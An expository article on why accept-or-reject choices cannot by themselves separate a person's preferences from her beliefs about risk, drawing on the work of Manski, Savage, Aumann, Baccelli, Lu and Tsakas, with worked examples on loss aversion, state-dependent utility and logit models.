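# Separating preferences from beliefs about risk in accept-or-reject choices

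## What an accept-or-reject choice reveals

In an accept-or-reject choice, a person considers one offer at a time and either takes it or declines it. The offer might be a bet, an insurance policy or an operation. Economists and psychologists have long used records of such choices to infer what people want, and machine learning researchers now do the same. This is harder when the person does not know what she will get. She may turn down a risky offer because she dreads the harm or because she thinks it is likely, and the refusal looks the same in either case.

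In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) made the general point that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations, so anyone who infers preferences from choices must first assume something about expectations. Economists commonly assume that people's expectations are correct, but Manski thought this assumption was often "implausible in the extreme".

### Three unknowns and an ambiguous word

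In the simplest case, the data are a list of offers, each marked accepted or rejected. The observer knows the features of every offer, such as the sum at stake or the premium, but not the chooser's utility (how much each outcome is worth to her) or her perceived risk (the probability of a bad outcome that she acts on). Her answers may also contain noise, because a slip or a passing mood can make her answer the same offer differently on another day.

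Perceived risk may be close to the true frequency or far from it. In 1994 the Survey of Economic Expectations asked Americans in the labour force to estimate their chance of various misfortunes in the coming year. Manski reports that the men put their chance of a burglary at 16 percent on average, while 5 percent of the men interviewed a year later had suffered one. The men's average forecast of being without health insurance was 15 percent, which matched the later rate. In another survey, American teenagers put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at about 20 percent on average, against a historical rate of 0.4 percent.

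Risk attitude, as distinct from perceived probability, is how a chooser values a gamble whose probabilities she has been told. It may come from the curvature of her utility, if each further dollar matters less to her than the one before, or from probability weighting, if she gives some probabilities more or less influence than their size warrants. A "risk parameter" can mean either the perceived probability or the attitude, and the literature does not use the terms consistently. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, list subjective beliefs among the sources of variation in "attitudes toward risk". Ericson, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus*, use "risk type" for the probability and "preference type" for the aversion.

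A person may behave as if an event had a 7 percent chance when its chance is 3 percent. If an experimenter has told her the chance is 3 percent, her behaviour reflects probability weighting. If the 3 percent is a researcher's own estimate from insurance records, she may believe the chance is 7 percent. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) uses this example. It shows that when a gamble depends only on whether one event happens, and that event always makes the chooser worse off, the models of probability weighting and mistaken belief reduce to the same equation, so no choice among such gambles can separate them.

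### The basic inequality

Expected-utility theory connects the unknowns to the answer. An expected-utility chooser multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability she attaches to it, adds up the products, and takes the option with the larger total. Let her wealth be w, and let the offer either add G to it or take L away. Write p for her perceived probability of losing and u for her utility. Refusing is worth u(w). Accepting is worth (1 − p) u(w + G) + p u(w − L). Subtract u(w) from both, and she accepts when

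(1 − p) g ≥ p d

where g = u(w + G) − u(w) is the utility of the gain and d = u(w) − u(w − L) is the disutility of the loss. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) d gives

p / (1 − p) ≤ g / d

So she accepts when the perceived odds of loss do not exceed the utility of the gain divided by the disutility of the loss.

An insurance buyer makes the same comparison in reverse, because accepting the offer removes a risk. In Ericson and colleagues' model, she buys when the odds of a loss, multiplied by the ratio of what the cover is worth in bad times to what the premium costs in good times, reach one. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a possible heart attack. They reduce how bad each of the four combinations of treatment and illness would be to one number, the probability of a heart attack at which the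 doctor starts to treat.

The derivation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the chooser whichever event occurs. When this assumption fails, economists call her utility state-dependent. The derivation also assumes that her choices contain no noise. With noise, the two sides of the inequality determine only how often she accepts, and the scale (spread) of the noise is another unknown.

Even without these complications, one answer gives a single inequality with two unknowns, the odds and the utility ratio, and doubling both would not change the answer.

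### A refused bet

Take a woman who refuses a coin toss that would win her 110 dollars or lose her 100. Suppose that sums of this size matter to her in proportion, except that she multiplies losses by a weight λ. Then g is 110, d is 100λ, and she refuses when

λ × p / (1 − p) > 1.1

If she thinks the coin is fair, her odds of losing are one, and her refusal means that λ is above 1.1, so she weighs losses more than 1.1 times as heavily as gains. If she weighs them equally, she must believe the odds of losing are above 1.1, meaning a chance of winning below 100/210, or about 0.476. Many other combinations of λ and odds would also explain her refusal. For example, with λ at 2 she would refuse even if she thought she had a 64 percent chance of winning.

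Another explanation for the refusal uses the same number. A woman who knows the coin is fair, and who weighs gains and losses equally, will still refuse if she gives winning a decision weight below 0.476 instead of 0.5. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Resolving Rabin's paradox* about the same bet at a tenth of the stakes. So a value below 0.476 could reflect a mistaken belief about the coin or an attitude to a coin she understands, and we can't tell which from her refusal alone.

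Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that ordinary curvature of utility, in which an extra dollar matters less as wealth rises, cannot plausibly explain the refusal. If she refuses because of curvature alone, the dollars just above her present wealth are worth on average at most 10/11 as much to her as the dollars just below it. If she would refuse from any level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous level with every 210 dollars she gains. Once she was 21,000 dollars richer, a dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. She would then turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's preferred explanation was loss aversion, the greater weight that people give to losses than to equal gains measured from where they stand, which λ represents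 in the example.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the competing explanations on 77 students in Rotterdam, using dice to set the chances. When offered an even chance of winning 11 euros or losing 10, 88 percent refused. The experimenters then measured each student's probability weighting and adjusted the chance of winning to cancel its effect; 87 percent still refused. Measured utility was roughly linear over these sums, and losses counted about twice as much as gains. This is good evidence that loss aversion caused the refusals, but establishing it required announced probabilities and a separate set of measurements, because the refusals alone were also consistent with pessimism.

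### Identification, and why more data may not help

Statisticians and economists call a parameter identified if no other value of it, under the same model, would produce the same distribution of observed choices. Dufour and Hsiao (2006), in *Identification*, call two sets of parameter values observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of data. They call a function of the parameters identifiable when any two observationally equivalent sets give it the same value. By this definition, a combination of two unknowns can be identified even when neither unknown is.

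An observer can keep the possible loss in the refused bet at 100 dollars and raise the gain gradually until the woman accepts, at just over 122 dollars. The observer then knows that λ multiplied by the odds she assigns to losing is about 1.22. She may think the coin is fair and have a λ of 1.22, or she may weigh gains and losses equally and put her chance of winning at 0.45. Both explanations predict the same answer to every bet of this form, at any stakes, so her choices identify only the product of λ and the odds.

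Partial identification lies in between, with the data narrowing a parameter to a set of values but not to a single one. If the observer knows that she thinks the coin is fair, and sees her refuse a gain of 110 and accept one of 150, then λ lies between 1.1 and 1.5. *A general theory of identification* (2020) calls the set of values that fit both the data and the assumptions the identification region. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) complained of his colleagues' "fixation" on single values, which had kept them from seeing the use of such bounds.

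More of the same data would not resolve either failure of identification. Manski distinguishes identification, which concerns what an observer could conclude from a sample of unlimited size, from statistical inference, which concerns the error that a limited sample adds. If the woman's answers are noisy, ten may be too few to tell whether she usually refuses the bet, and ten thousand would be enough. But even ten thousand refusals of the same bet would not separate her belief from her dislike of losing.

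Giving people more options than yes and no does not always separate preferences from beliefs either. Manski works through the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and gets nothing if the other player rejects the split. He imagines proposers with one of two aims, money for themselves or a strong form of fairness, and one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Of the six resulting types, each free to offer any share, four offer exactly half. Experimenters had taken even splits as evidence that people care about fairness, but a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected also offers half.

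Heckman (2023) describes nuisance parameters as those of no direct interest that an analyst may need in order to identify the others. Which unknown is the nuisance depends on the research question. An economist studying tastes would treat perceived risk as the nuisance, while a health department that wants to know whether smokers understand the dangers would treat taste as the nuisance.

### Why it matters

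Predicting the woman's answer to the same bet doesn't require separating her preferences from her beliefs, but predicting her answer when the bet or her information changes can. One version of her is loss-averse (λ of 1.22) and thinks the coin is fair. The other is a pessimist (λ of 1) who puts her chance of winning at 0.45. If both learn for certain that the coin is fair, the pessimist accepts the bet of 110 against 100, while the loss-averse woman still refuses because she has learned nothing new. They also differ if, before learning this, they are offered the same bet on the other side of the coin. The pessimist accepts because she thinks that side has a 55 percent chance, and the loss-averse woman refuses again.

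The stakes can also be changed so that no outcome counts as a loss. If each of them can choose between 100 dollars for certain and a coin toss that pays 210 or nothing, the loss-averse woman gambles, because half of 210 is more than 100. The pessimist values the gamble at 94.50 and takes the sure money. Bleichrodt and colleagues ran a version of this comparison. When their students received an extra payment and then faced a possible loss, 78 percent chose the safe option. When the same final sums were presented only as gains, 62 percent did. Loss aversion predicts such a drop, but it was modest and only just statistically significant, and most students chose the safe option even when they could not lose anything.

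The same thing happens with market demand. In their 2018 survey, Barseghyan and colleagues imagine households that each face a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000 dollars, and an economist who has observed how many buy full insurance at every price. In one model, the households know the correct probabilities and are strongly averse to risk. In the other, they act as if the chance were 10 percent and are less averse. Both models fit the observed demand exactly. But if a regulator then requires every policy to have a 2,500 dollar deductible, the model with correct probabilities predicts higher demand for the new policies than the other does. The models also have different implications for welfare. If households overinsure because they misjudge the odds, their willingness to pay doesn't settle whether an economist should evaluate their welfare using their own beliefs or the true frequencies.

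Such predictions require separating preferences from beliefs, but that may not be enough. Manski points out that knowing what people believed when they made the observed choices is sufficient only if the new situation leaves those beliefs unchanged or changes them in an obvious way. A public warning or a new law may change them unpredictably, and then the forecaster also needs to know how people form beliefs. Manski wrote that "little is known" about this.

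### Ways out

Researchers have tried five ways to separate preferences from beliefs. The first is to vary the stakes, which works better when utility is curved than in the coin example. Ericson and colleagues show that a single yes-or-no insurance offer cannot even rule out that all buyers have the same preferences, while offers that differ suitably in cover and price put bounds on both preferences and perceived risks. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) claim to identify both beliefs and preferences from choices that people make over time, without assuming that the beliefs are correct. The second way is to vary the information, so that the same person decides at many different probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell recover the doctor's trade-off this way, but they assume that doctor and observer both know the probabilities. The third is to observe outcomes, such as insurance claims, which reveal true risk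 but help with perceived risk only if buyers judge their own risk correctly. The fourth, which Manski proposes, is to ask people for their beliefs, and it depends on people reporting the beliefs they act on. The fifth is to assume that beliefs are correct, or at least that the researcher knows how people form them. This requires no extra data, but a wrong assumption can lead to badly wrong conclusions. For example, if young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what schooling will earn them, an economist who assumes that they take it into account may conclude from their choices that they do not care about the money.

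## Bets on an event that changes what money is worth

A coin toss changes nothing in a person's life except the money she wins or loses. A house fire or a serious illness may also change what she can do with a dollar or how much she cares about having one. The basic inequality for an accept-or-reject choice does not account for this, and neither does the classical method for inferring people's beliefs from their bets.

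### From bets to a probability

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed to measure a person's beliefs by the bets she would take, assuming that she maximises expected utility. Neth (2019) sets out the method in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*. The observer first looks for an event that the person thinks has a probability of one half. If she prefers one prize to another, but does not care which prize she gets if the event happens and which she gets if it doesn't, she must think the two outcomes equally likely. The observer can then use gambles on that event to compare differences in utility between prizes. If the person is indifferent between an even chance of a or d and an even chance of b or c, the difference in utility between a and b equals the difference between c and d. Enough of these comparisons produce a utility scale.

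With the scale in hand, the observer can measure her belief in any other event E. He finds a sure prize m that she values exactly as much as a bet that pays b if E happens and w if it does not. Expected utility then gives

p(E) = [u(m) − u(w)] / [u(b) − u(w)]

Suppose a bet that pays 100 dollars if it rains is worth 30 dollars to someone. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she puts the chance of rain at 30 percent.

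In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probability and utility from a person's preferences among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If her preferences satisfy his postulates, they rank acts by expected utility, using a unique set of probabilities. One relevant postulate requires that a person who prefers 50 dollars to 20 still prefers it given any event she doesn't treat as impossible. Another requires her bets to rank events the same way whatever the prize. If she would rather have a 100-dollar prize depend on rain than on snow, she must prefer the same for a 10-dollar prize.

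These postulates restrict how her preferences may change from one event to another, but they do not imply that a dollar is worth the same to her after every event. Savage's probability is unique only if the observer also requires the same utility function for every event. Ramsey's method has the same gap. He wanted his half-probability event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person does not care in itself whether it happens. But an observer cannot establish that from her bets, as Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. She would also be indifferent between getting the better prize if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't happen if she gave the event a one-third chance and it made money twice as valuable to her.

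### Two beliefs, one set of choices

The failure takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be a woman's probability for some harm, and let u₁ and u₀ be her utility for money with and without the harm. A bet that leaves her with x after the harm and y otherwise is worth

p u₁(x) + (1 − p) u₀(y)

Multiplying p by any positive number k and dividing u₁ by k leaves the total unchanged. The two weights, kp and 1 − p, no longer add up to one, so both must be divided by their sum. This scales the value of every bet by the same factor, so the ranking of bets stays the same. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* contains the same method for any number of states, with a separate factor for each.

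Suppose a woman gives the harm a 10 percent chance and values money equally whether or not it happens. Multiplying her probability of harm by k = 9/4 gives weights of 0.225 for harm and 0.9 for no harm, which become 0.2 and 0.8 when divided by their sum. She therefore makes the same choices as a woman who gives the harm a 20 percent chance and would value money 4/9 as much after it. If utility is proportional to money, both will pay at most 10 dollars for a policy that pays 100 dollars after the harm. They also agree about every other bet on the harm, whatever the stakes or the shape of the underlying utility function they share.

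In the coin example, offering a bet on the other side of the coin identified the pessimist. Here, offering a bet against the harm does not distinguish the women, because it involves the same two products of probability and utility. Observing every choice they could make between such bets would not help either. Tsakas (2025) shows in *Belief identification by proxy* that the complete ranking still fits any belief that gives each state some chance. For example, it also fits a woman who thinks the harm is as likely as not and to whom money would be worth a ninth as much after it. The bets identify only the odds of the harm multiplied by the relative worth of money after it, which is 1/9 in all three cases.

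### The letters of 1971

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the objection with Savage in a 1971 exchange of letters, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published. In Aumann's example, a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone offers him bets to learn what he thinks of her chances. Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it" until something better turned up.

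Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers four versions of the husband, which differ in whether the observer can tell from his bets that something is wrong. One husband would become more cautious as a widower, with utility equal to the square root of his winnings. Suppose he thinks his wife's survival and death are equally likely. For a prize of 100 dollars, he would rather bet on an event with a 10 percent chance, which can occur only if she survives, than on her death. For a prize of 9 dollars, he would rather bet on her death. These bets contradict each other and violate Savage's postulates, so the observer at least knows that something is wrong. The same is true of a husband who would become ascetic and prefer less money to more.

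The other two husbands satisfy every postulate. The first would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum would matter to him. He never pays anything for a bet on her death, so by Savage's method he counts as thinking it impossible. The second would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died. He thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but by the same method he counts as giving her two chances in three of surviving. Baccelli concludes that bets which satisfy all the postulates establish only that if a person cares about what she wins when an event occurs, she gives that event some chance above zero.

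Savage also thought that Aumann had described the consequences wrongly. On his view, the husband is choosing between consequences like "50 dollars and my wife is dead" and "50 dollars and my wife is alive", rather than between sums of money, and the worth of these consequences need not vary with the state. But Savage's theory requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including ones where the husband receives "50 dollars and my wife is alive" when the operation has killed her. Baccelli adds that describing consequences this way rules out state-dependent utility by definition, which insurance economists routinely use.

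Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argue more generally in *State-dependent utilities* (1990) that the probability is unique only relative to what the observer counts as a constant outcome. Baccelli's later paper illustrates this with two currencies. Suppose a euro will trade for one dollar if some event happens and for two dollars if it doesn't, and a woman is willing to bet dollars at even odds on the event. If the observer treats a dollar as the constant, she gives the event a probability of one half. If he offers the bets in euros and treats a euro as the constant, her probability is one third, because a euro is worth twice as many dollars when the event fails. Each probability is unique for its currency, but he cannot tell from her bets which currency to use.

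### Is the convention harmless?

Many decision theorists accept the state-independent probability as a convention, because the rival accounts of a person's beliefs and utilities all predict the same bets. Some go further and stop separating belief from utility, keeping only their product for each event. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict which insurance policies someone will buy, and Tsakas agrees.

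The convention holds even after some new information. Suppose the women who put the chance of harm at 10 and 20 percent both see a test result that is four times as likely if the harm is coming as if it is not. Each multiplies her odds by four, and they still make identical choices.

But suppose both women learn from a source they trust that the chance of harm is 15 percent. The woman who believed it was 10 percent will now pay up to 15 dollars for 100 dollars of cover, instead of 10. The woman who believed it was 20 percent will cut her limit to about 7.30 dollars. A campaign to inform people of the risk would therefore move the two women's limits in opposite directions, and no one could have predicted either direction from their earlier bets.

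The convention also fails when someone wants to know what the bettor actually believes. Baccelli imagines the husband in Aumann's story as a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation. If he would enjoy everything half as much after her death, she will infer from his bets that he gives her a two in three chance of surviving when he thinks the chance is one in two. Tsakas is more concerned with research on motivated beliefs. Partisans in the United States give their own candidate better odds than their opponents do, and psychologists often interpret this as wishful thinking. If a dollar is worth more to a partisan when her side wins, some of the gap comes from how researchers measured it.

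### Imagined probabilities

Measuring the belief itself requires a different kind of data. In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed asking people about situations in which the probabilities are given. Karni and Schmeidler developed the idea into a theorem, which Baccelli explains in his 2015 paper.

From ordinary bets, the observer learns the product of probability and utility for each event. The observer then asks the woman to rank imaginary lotteries over combinations such as "the harm and 90 dollars", with the chance of each combination stated. Since the lottery fixes the chance of the harm, her answer doesn't depend on her own belief about it. If the stated chance of the harm is even, she might say that 90 extra dollars after it would be worth as much to her as 40 extra dollars without it. Money is then worth 4/9 as much to her after the harm. The observer knows from her bets that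 the odds times this ratio equal 1/9, so her odds are 1/4 and she believes the harm has a 20 percent chance. The theorem also requires her real and imaginary preferences to agree about money once the event is fixed, which the observer can check.

Baccelli thinks the full method has a serious drawback. It asks a person to compare lotteries that carry different chances of the harm, which amounts to asking whether she would rather face one prospect while believing the harm has a 10 percent chance or another while believing it has a 60 percent chance. Nobody makes that choice, because people act on the beliefs they have. Her answers are therefore reports about imagined situations, and economists turned to bets because they distrusted such reports. Even with these answers, the method cannot measure how likely the devastated husband thinks his wife's death is, though it can show that he thinks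 it possible and would be indifferent to money after it.

### Bets that change the odds

Drèze's own solution, from 1961, uses real choices by people who can affect the event. Their influence gives the observer several beliefs for each person instead of one, and a false account of that person's utility must fit all of them. Economists usually regard such influence as a nuisance, because an archer who stands to win 100 dollars if he misses the target will miss on purpose, and his bets then reveal little about his aim.

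Suppose a woman takes great care when she holds one bet, so that she gives the harm a 10 percent chance, and less care when she holds another, so that she gives it 30 percent. Suppose too that one utility function for both events fits her choices. A rival account would multiply her probability of harm by some number A and her probability of no harm by B, adjusting the utilities to compensate. Since the new probabilities must add up to one under each bet,

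0.1A + 0.9B = 1 and 0.3A + 0.7B = 1

The only solution is A = B = 1, so the rival account is the same as the original. With only the first equation, A could be 2 and B 8/9, which gives the 20 percent belief again. Baccelli's 2019 paper proves more generally that if the woman's bets lead her to as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and a single utility function fits her choices, then no utility function that varies with the event can also fit them.

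The proof assumes that influencing the event takes her no effort or expense, or always the same amount, and that a dollar in a given event is worth the same whichever bet she holds. Taking care usually requires some effort or expense. Many people whose beliefs are of interest, like the husband in the hospital waiting room, have no influence over the event at all.

Drèze and Rustichini held that influence of this kind was the only way to identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli disagrees, because the algebra requires only that the probability change from bet to bet. It can change without any influence if a person judges each bet by the least favourable of several probabilities they consider possible. If an expected-utility maximiser cannot affect the event, their choices still do not identify their beliefs.

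### Choices before and after information

Jay Lu, an economist at UCLA, uses information to vary beliefs, on the idea that news about an event changes what a person believes but not what she wants. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a manager who hires few applicants from a minority group, either because he dislikes them or because he thinks they are less qualified. If the firm introduces a test of ability, his decisions should follow the applicants' actual ability more closely, and how his hiring changes depends on which explanation is right.

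Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, turns this into a theorem about stochastic choice, meaning data on how often a person or group picks each option. Without seeing the information people receive, an observer can identify both their beliefs and their state-dependent utilities from their choice frequencies under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer knows the signal structure, meaning how often each signal arrives in each state. *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk on an earlier version of the paper, lists the assumptions that the chooser is Bayesian and that signals affect her beliefs but not her tastes.

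People with different information accept different prices, so how often they accept each price can be used in place of the signals that researchers can't see. In his dissertation, *Essays on Beliefs and Behavior*, Lu (2014) adds a fixed payment to a set of options and gradually lowers it, recording how often people prefer something in the original set. These frequencies give the distribution of values people place on the set, and so of the beliefs behind those values.

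An example shows why two treatments are enough. A woman believes the harm has a 20 percent chance of happening, and money would be worth 4/9 as much to her if it did. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same either way infers that her belief is 10 percent. She then takes a test that comes back positive a quarter of the time. A positive result raises her belief to 50 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 10. Weighted by their chances, these average to 20 percent, because a Bayesian cannot expect information to move her belief in a particular direction. But the observer infers new beliefs of 30.8 and 4.7 percent, which average to 11.2 percent. A Bayesian's average belief cannot rise from 10 percent to 11.2, so his assumption about money must be wrong. Only a value of 4/9 keeps the average equal to the belief he infers before the test, and with that value he correctly infers 20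 percent.

If he knows how the test works, he can skip the comparison. This test is positive for 62.5 percent of people who will suffer the harm and about 15.6 percent of those who will not. If 25 percent of the choices reflect a positive result, the prior chance of harm must be 20 percent, because only that chance gives an overall positive rate of 25 percent.

This last calculation can go wrong when people have mistaken beliefs, because it infers the 20 percent from how often positive results actually arrive. A different woman might value money equally in both events and believe the harm has a 10 percent chance when the true rate is 20 percent. Given the same test, a positive result raises her belief to 30.8 percent, a negative one lowers it to 4.7 percent, and a quarter of her results are positive. She makes the same choices with the same frequencies as the woman in the example, before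 and after the test. Lu's model rules her out by requiring the beliefs that follow the signals, weighted by the signals' observed frequencies, to average to the prior belief. If that condition fails, the method would mistake her error about the risk for a preference.

The method also needs many comparable choices. Tsakas notes that these are available in hiring and loan approvals, but not for a single event such as the next presidential election.

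### Detecting a misreported belief

Experimenters who want beliefs usually ask for them and pay for accuracy. A scoring rule, the standard device, pays more the closer the stated probability comes to what happens. Some versions pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that the curvature of a person's utility for money does not distort her answer. But a scoring rule is still a menu of bets. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives what an expected-utility maximiser will report:

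reported odds = actual odds × (worth of the prize if the event occurs / worth of the prize if it does not)

A woman who believes the harm has a 20 percent chance of happening, and to whom the prize would be worth 4/9 as much if it did, reports 10 percent because that is her best choice. A larger prize does not remove this distortion unless it changes that 4/9 ratio.

Tsakas proposes one further question, which shows the direction of the error but not its size. The experimenter needs an action that everyone agrees makes the event more likely, even if nobody knows by how much. If a Democrat is asked how likely her party's candidate is to win, the action could be a donation to the campaign. After stating her belief, she chooses between two coin tosses. The first pays her 10,000 dollars and donates another 10,000 dollars to the campaign if the coin lands heads, and does neither if it lands tails.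 The second pays her the same prize on heads and makes the same donation on tails.

The donation has the same even chance whichever option she chooses, so her choice cannot help the candidate. It only determines whether the prize comes with the donation, which improves his chances, or without it. She will want the two together only if money is worth more to her when he wins, and in that case the formula implies that she has overstated his chances. If she prefers them apart, she has understated his chances, and if she is indifferent, her report was accurate. The method fails if she cares about the action itself. Tsakas gives the example of an economist who is forecasting whether a journal will accept her paper and would object to anyone lobbying the editor.

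His 2025 paper proposes a way to infer the whole belief by asking about something else. A man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife is indifferent to an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery. Now suppose he is in a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took, so a scoring rule can safely elicit her beliefs about which it was. She puts the chance that he had the drug at 80 percent if he recovers and 40 percent if he does not. These figures fit the 50 percent overall chance of the drug only if his overall chance of recovery is 25 percent. The chance that he both gets the placebo and recovers is therefore 5 percent (a fifth of 25). Since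 half the patients get the placebo, she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering without the drug.

Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where the analyst replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The new assumptions are that she does not care about the treatment once she knows the outcome, that she accepts the 50 percent figure, and that the placebo leaves her original belief unchanged. Choices cannot confirm any of them. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If she had said 45 percent instead of 40, the same steps would have given a belief of about 6 percent. Tsakas also calculates that, with these invented numbers, a 10 percent belief fits her insurance choice only if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers. A researcher who found such a ratio in real data would have good reason to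 doubt one of the assumptions.

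## Binary logit and probit models of risky offers

Unlike most of the bettors described so far, real people don't always give the same answer to the same bet. Economists usually allow for this with a logit or probit model, which gives the probability that someone accepts an offer with certain features. Researchers use these models to estimate how much money people want for bearing a risk. That estimate combines how bad the harm would be with how likely people think it is, and the separate coefficients also depend on how erratic the choices are.

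### Latent utility and the noise scale

Suppose a firm offers a woman x dollars for a day's work that carries a stated risk r of an injury. The firm pays in advance, and she spends the money before she starts. Let b be the utility of a dollar to her, D the disutility of the injury, and a the net appeal of everything else about the job. If she takes the stated risk at face value, the utility of accepting, compared with refusing, is

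a + b x − D r + σ ε

The last term is the noise, a random draw ε with a mean of zero and a fixed spread, multiplied by the noise scale σ. If the data come from many people who each answer once, ε also includes whatever the researcher has not measured about them. Economists call the whole sum latent utility because nobody observes it. They see only whether she accepts, which she does when the sum is above zero.

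A logit model assumes that ε follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve that a probit model uses. The probability that she accepts is then

1 / (1 + exp[−(a + b x − D r) / σ])

Multiplying a, b, D and σ by ten leaves the fraction inside the brackets unchanged, so the probability of accepting any offer stays the same. Even an unlimited number of answers would therefore identify only a/σ, b/σ and D/σ. A woman with strong feelings about money and injury, and proportionally larger swings in mood, accepts every offer as often as a calmer woman with milder feelings.

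Researchers handle this with a normalisation, a convention that fixes what the data cannot determine. Canay, in *Lecture 12*, gives the usual choices, which are to set σ, one of the coefficients, or the length of the coefficient vector to one. Probit software sets the standard deviation of the noise to one. Logit software in effect sets it to about 1.81, which is largely why logit coefficients are roughly 1.6 times the probit coefficients for the same data. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), in *Lecture 9*, says that setting σ to one is not a meaningful assumption. That is right for predicting the choices of a single group, but not necessarily for comparing groups.

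Suppose a logit model of the woman's answers gives coefficients of 0.02 per dollar and −40 per unit of risk, where one unit is the difference between no risk and certain injury. One percentage point of risk then lowers the index (the fraction in the formula) by 0.4, and 20 dollars raises it by the same amount. If a is zero, she accepts 20 dollars for a 1 percent risk half the time, and 70 dollars for the same risk 73 percent of the time. A probit model would give coefficients of about 0.0125 and −25. In both models, dividing the size of the risk coefficient by the money coefficient gives 2,000 dollars per unit of risk, and σ cancels in this ratio of scaled coefficients.

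The ratio also describes her behaviour directly. Canay notes that the ratio of two coefficients equals the ratio of the two variables' effects on the probability of accepting. When she is equally likely to accept or refuse, one more dollar raises her chance of accepting by about half a percentage point, and one more percentage point of risk lowers it by about ten points. When she accepts 90 percent of the time, the effects are only 0.18 and 3.6 points. In both cases, about 20 dollars offsets a percentage point of risk.

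### Adding perceived risk

It is tempting to conclude that the injury is worth 2,000 dollars to her, meaning that she would need 2,000 dollars to make up for it. But she may not believe the firm's figures. Suppose she acts on a risk of θr, where r is the stated risk and θ is a positive number. With θ at 2, she treats a stated risk of 1 percent as 2 percent. The cause may be distrust of the firm or probability weighting, which again lead to the same equation. (A constant θ makes sense only for small risks, since θr can't exceed one.)

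The risk coefficient is now −θD/σ, and dividing its size by the money coefficient b/σ gives

θ × D / b

The 2,000 dollars is therefore θ multiplied by D, the worth of the injury to her. If θ is 1, the injury is worth 2,000 dollars. If θ is 2, it is worth 1,000, and if θ is 0.5, it is worth 4,000. Three women with these different values would accept any given offer equally often. Dividing out the noise scale does not separate θ from D, because both affect only the risk term.

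As in the earlier examples, new information would make the two women's choices differ. If both learned that the stated risks are correct, the woman who had doubled them would need 10 dollars instead of 20 to offset each percentage point, and the woman who had halved them would need 40. A court that set compensation for the injury itself at 2,000 dollars would overpay the first woman and underpay the second.

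A belief that doesn't vary across offers is even harder to detect. Suppose the woman accepts the firm's figures but thinks every job carries a further 2 percent risk. With D/σ at 40, this lowers the index by 0.8 on every offer. A dislike of the work that 40 dollars would just offset, such as having to get up at five, lowers it by the same amount. Both end up in the intercept, a/σ, and a researcher can estimate only their sum from her choices. If she ignored the firm's figures and acted on one fixed belief about the danger, the coefficient on the stated risk would be zero, and a researcher might conclude that she doesn't mind being injured.

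### A loss that depends on the harm

One way to separate θ from D is to attach a known sum of money to the injury. Suppose some offers require the woman to pay m dollars for damaged equipment if she is injured. The latent utility of accepting becomes

a + b x − θ r (D + b m) + σ ε

A logit model can include the product of r and m as another feature of the offer, with coefficient −θb/σ. Dividing the coefficient's absolute value by b/σ cancels the noise scale and the utility of a dollar, leaving θ. If the coefficient is −0.04 and b/σ is 0.02, θ is 2. The injury is then as bad for her as losing 1,000 dollars.

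She treats a stated 1 percent chance of losing 100 dollars like a certain loss of 2 dollars, so she must be doubling the chance. This inference requires m to vary separately from r. If every contract carried the same 500-dollar charge, the charge would only make the risk coefficient larger, and the observer would again have one number from which to estimate two unknowns.

The repair assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her after an injury as before it. If utility is instead state-dependent, and money is worth half as much to her once she is hurt, the coefficient on r times m is −θb/2σ. The same estimate of −0.04 then implies that θ is 4 and the injury is worth 500 dollars. This calculation assumes that she has spent the fee before any injury. If she still held it afterward, it would also lose half its worth, and her response to the fee would weaken as the risk rose. The researcher could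 in principle detect this, but with a stated risk of 1 percent and θ at 4, the response would weaken by only 2 percent, too little to detect in most data sets.

Loss aversion produces the same coefficient. The fee is a gain and the equipment charge is a loss, so a woman who took the stated risks at face value but gave losses twice the weight of gains would also have a coefficient of minus 0.04 on r times m. A researcher can avoid this mistake by making both sums losses, for example by letting people pay a sure amount for a safer version of the same job. Loss aversion then multiplies both money coefficients and cancels when the researcher divides one by the other.

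### When the shape of the noise is unknown

Logit and probit models assume that the researcher knows the shape of the noise and that its spread is the same for every offer. Both assumptions have little justification beyond convenience. In work published from 1975 onwards, Manski studied what researchers can learn from choices without them.

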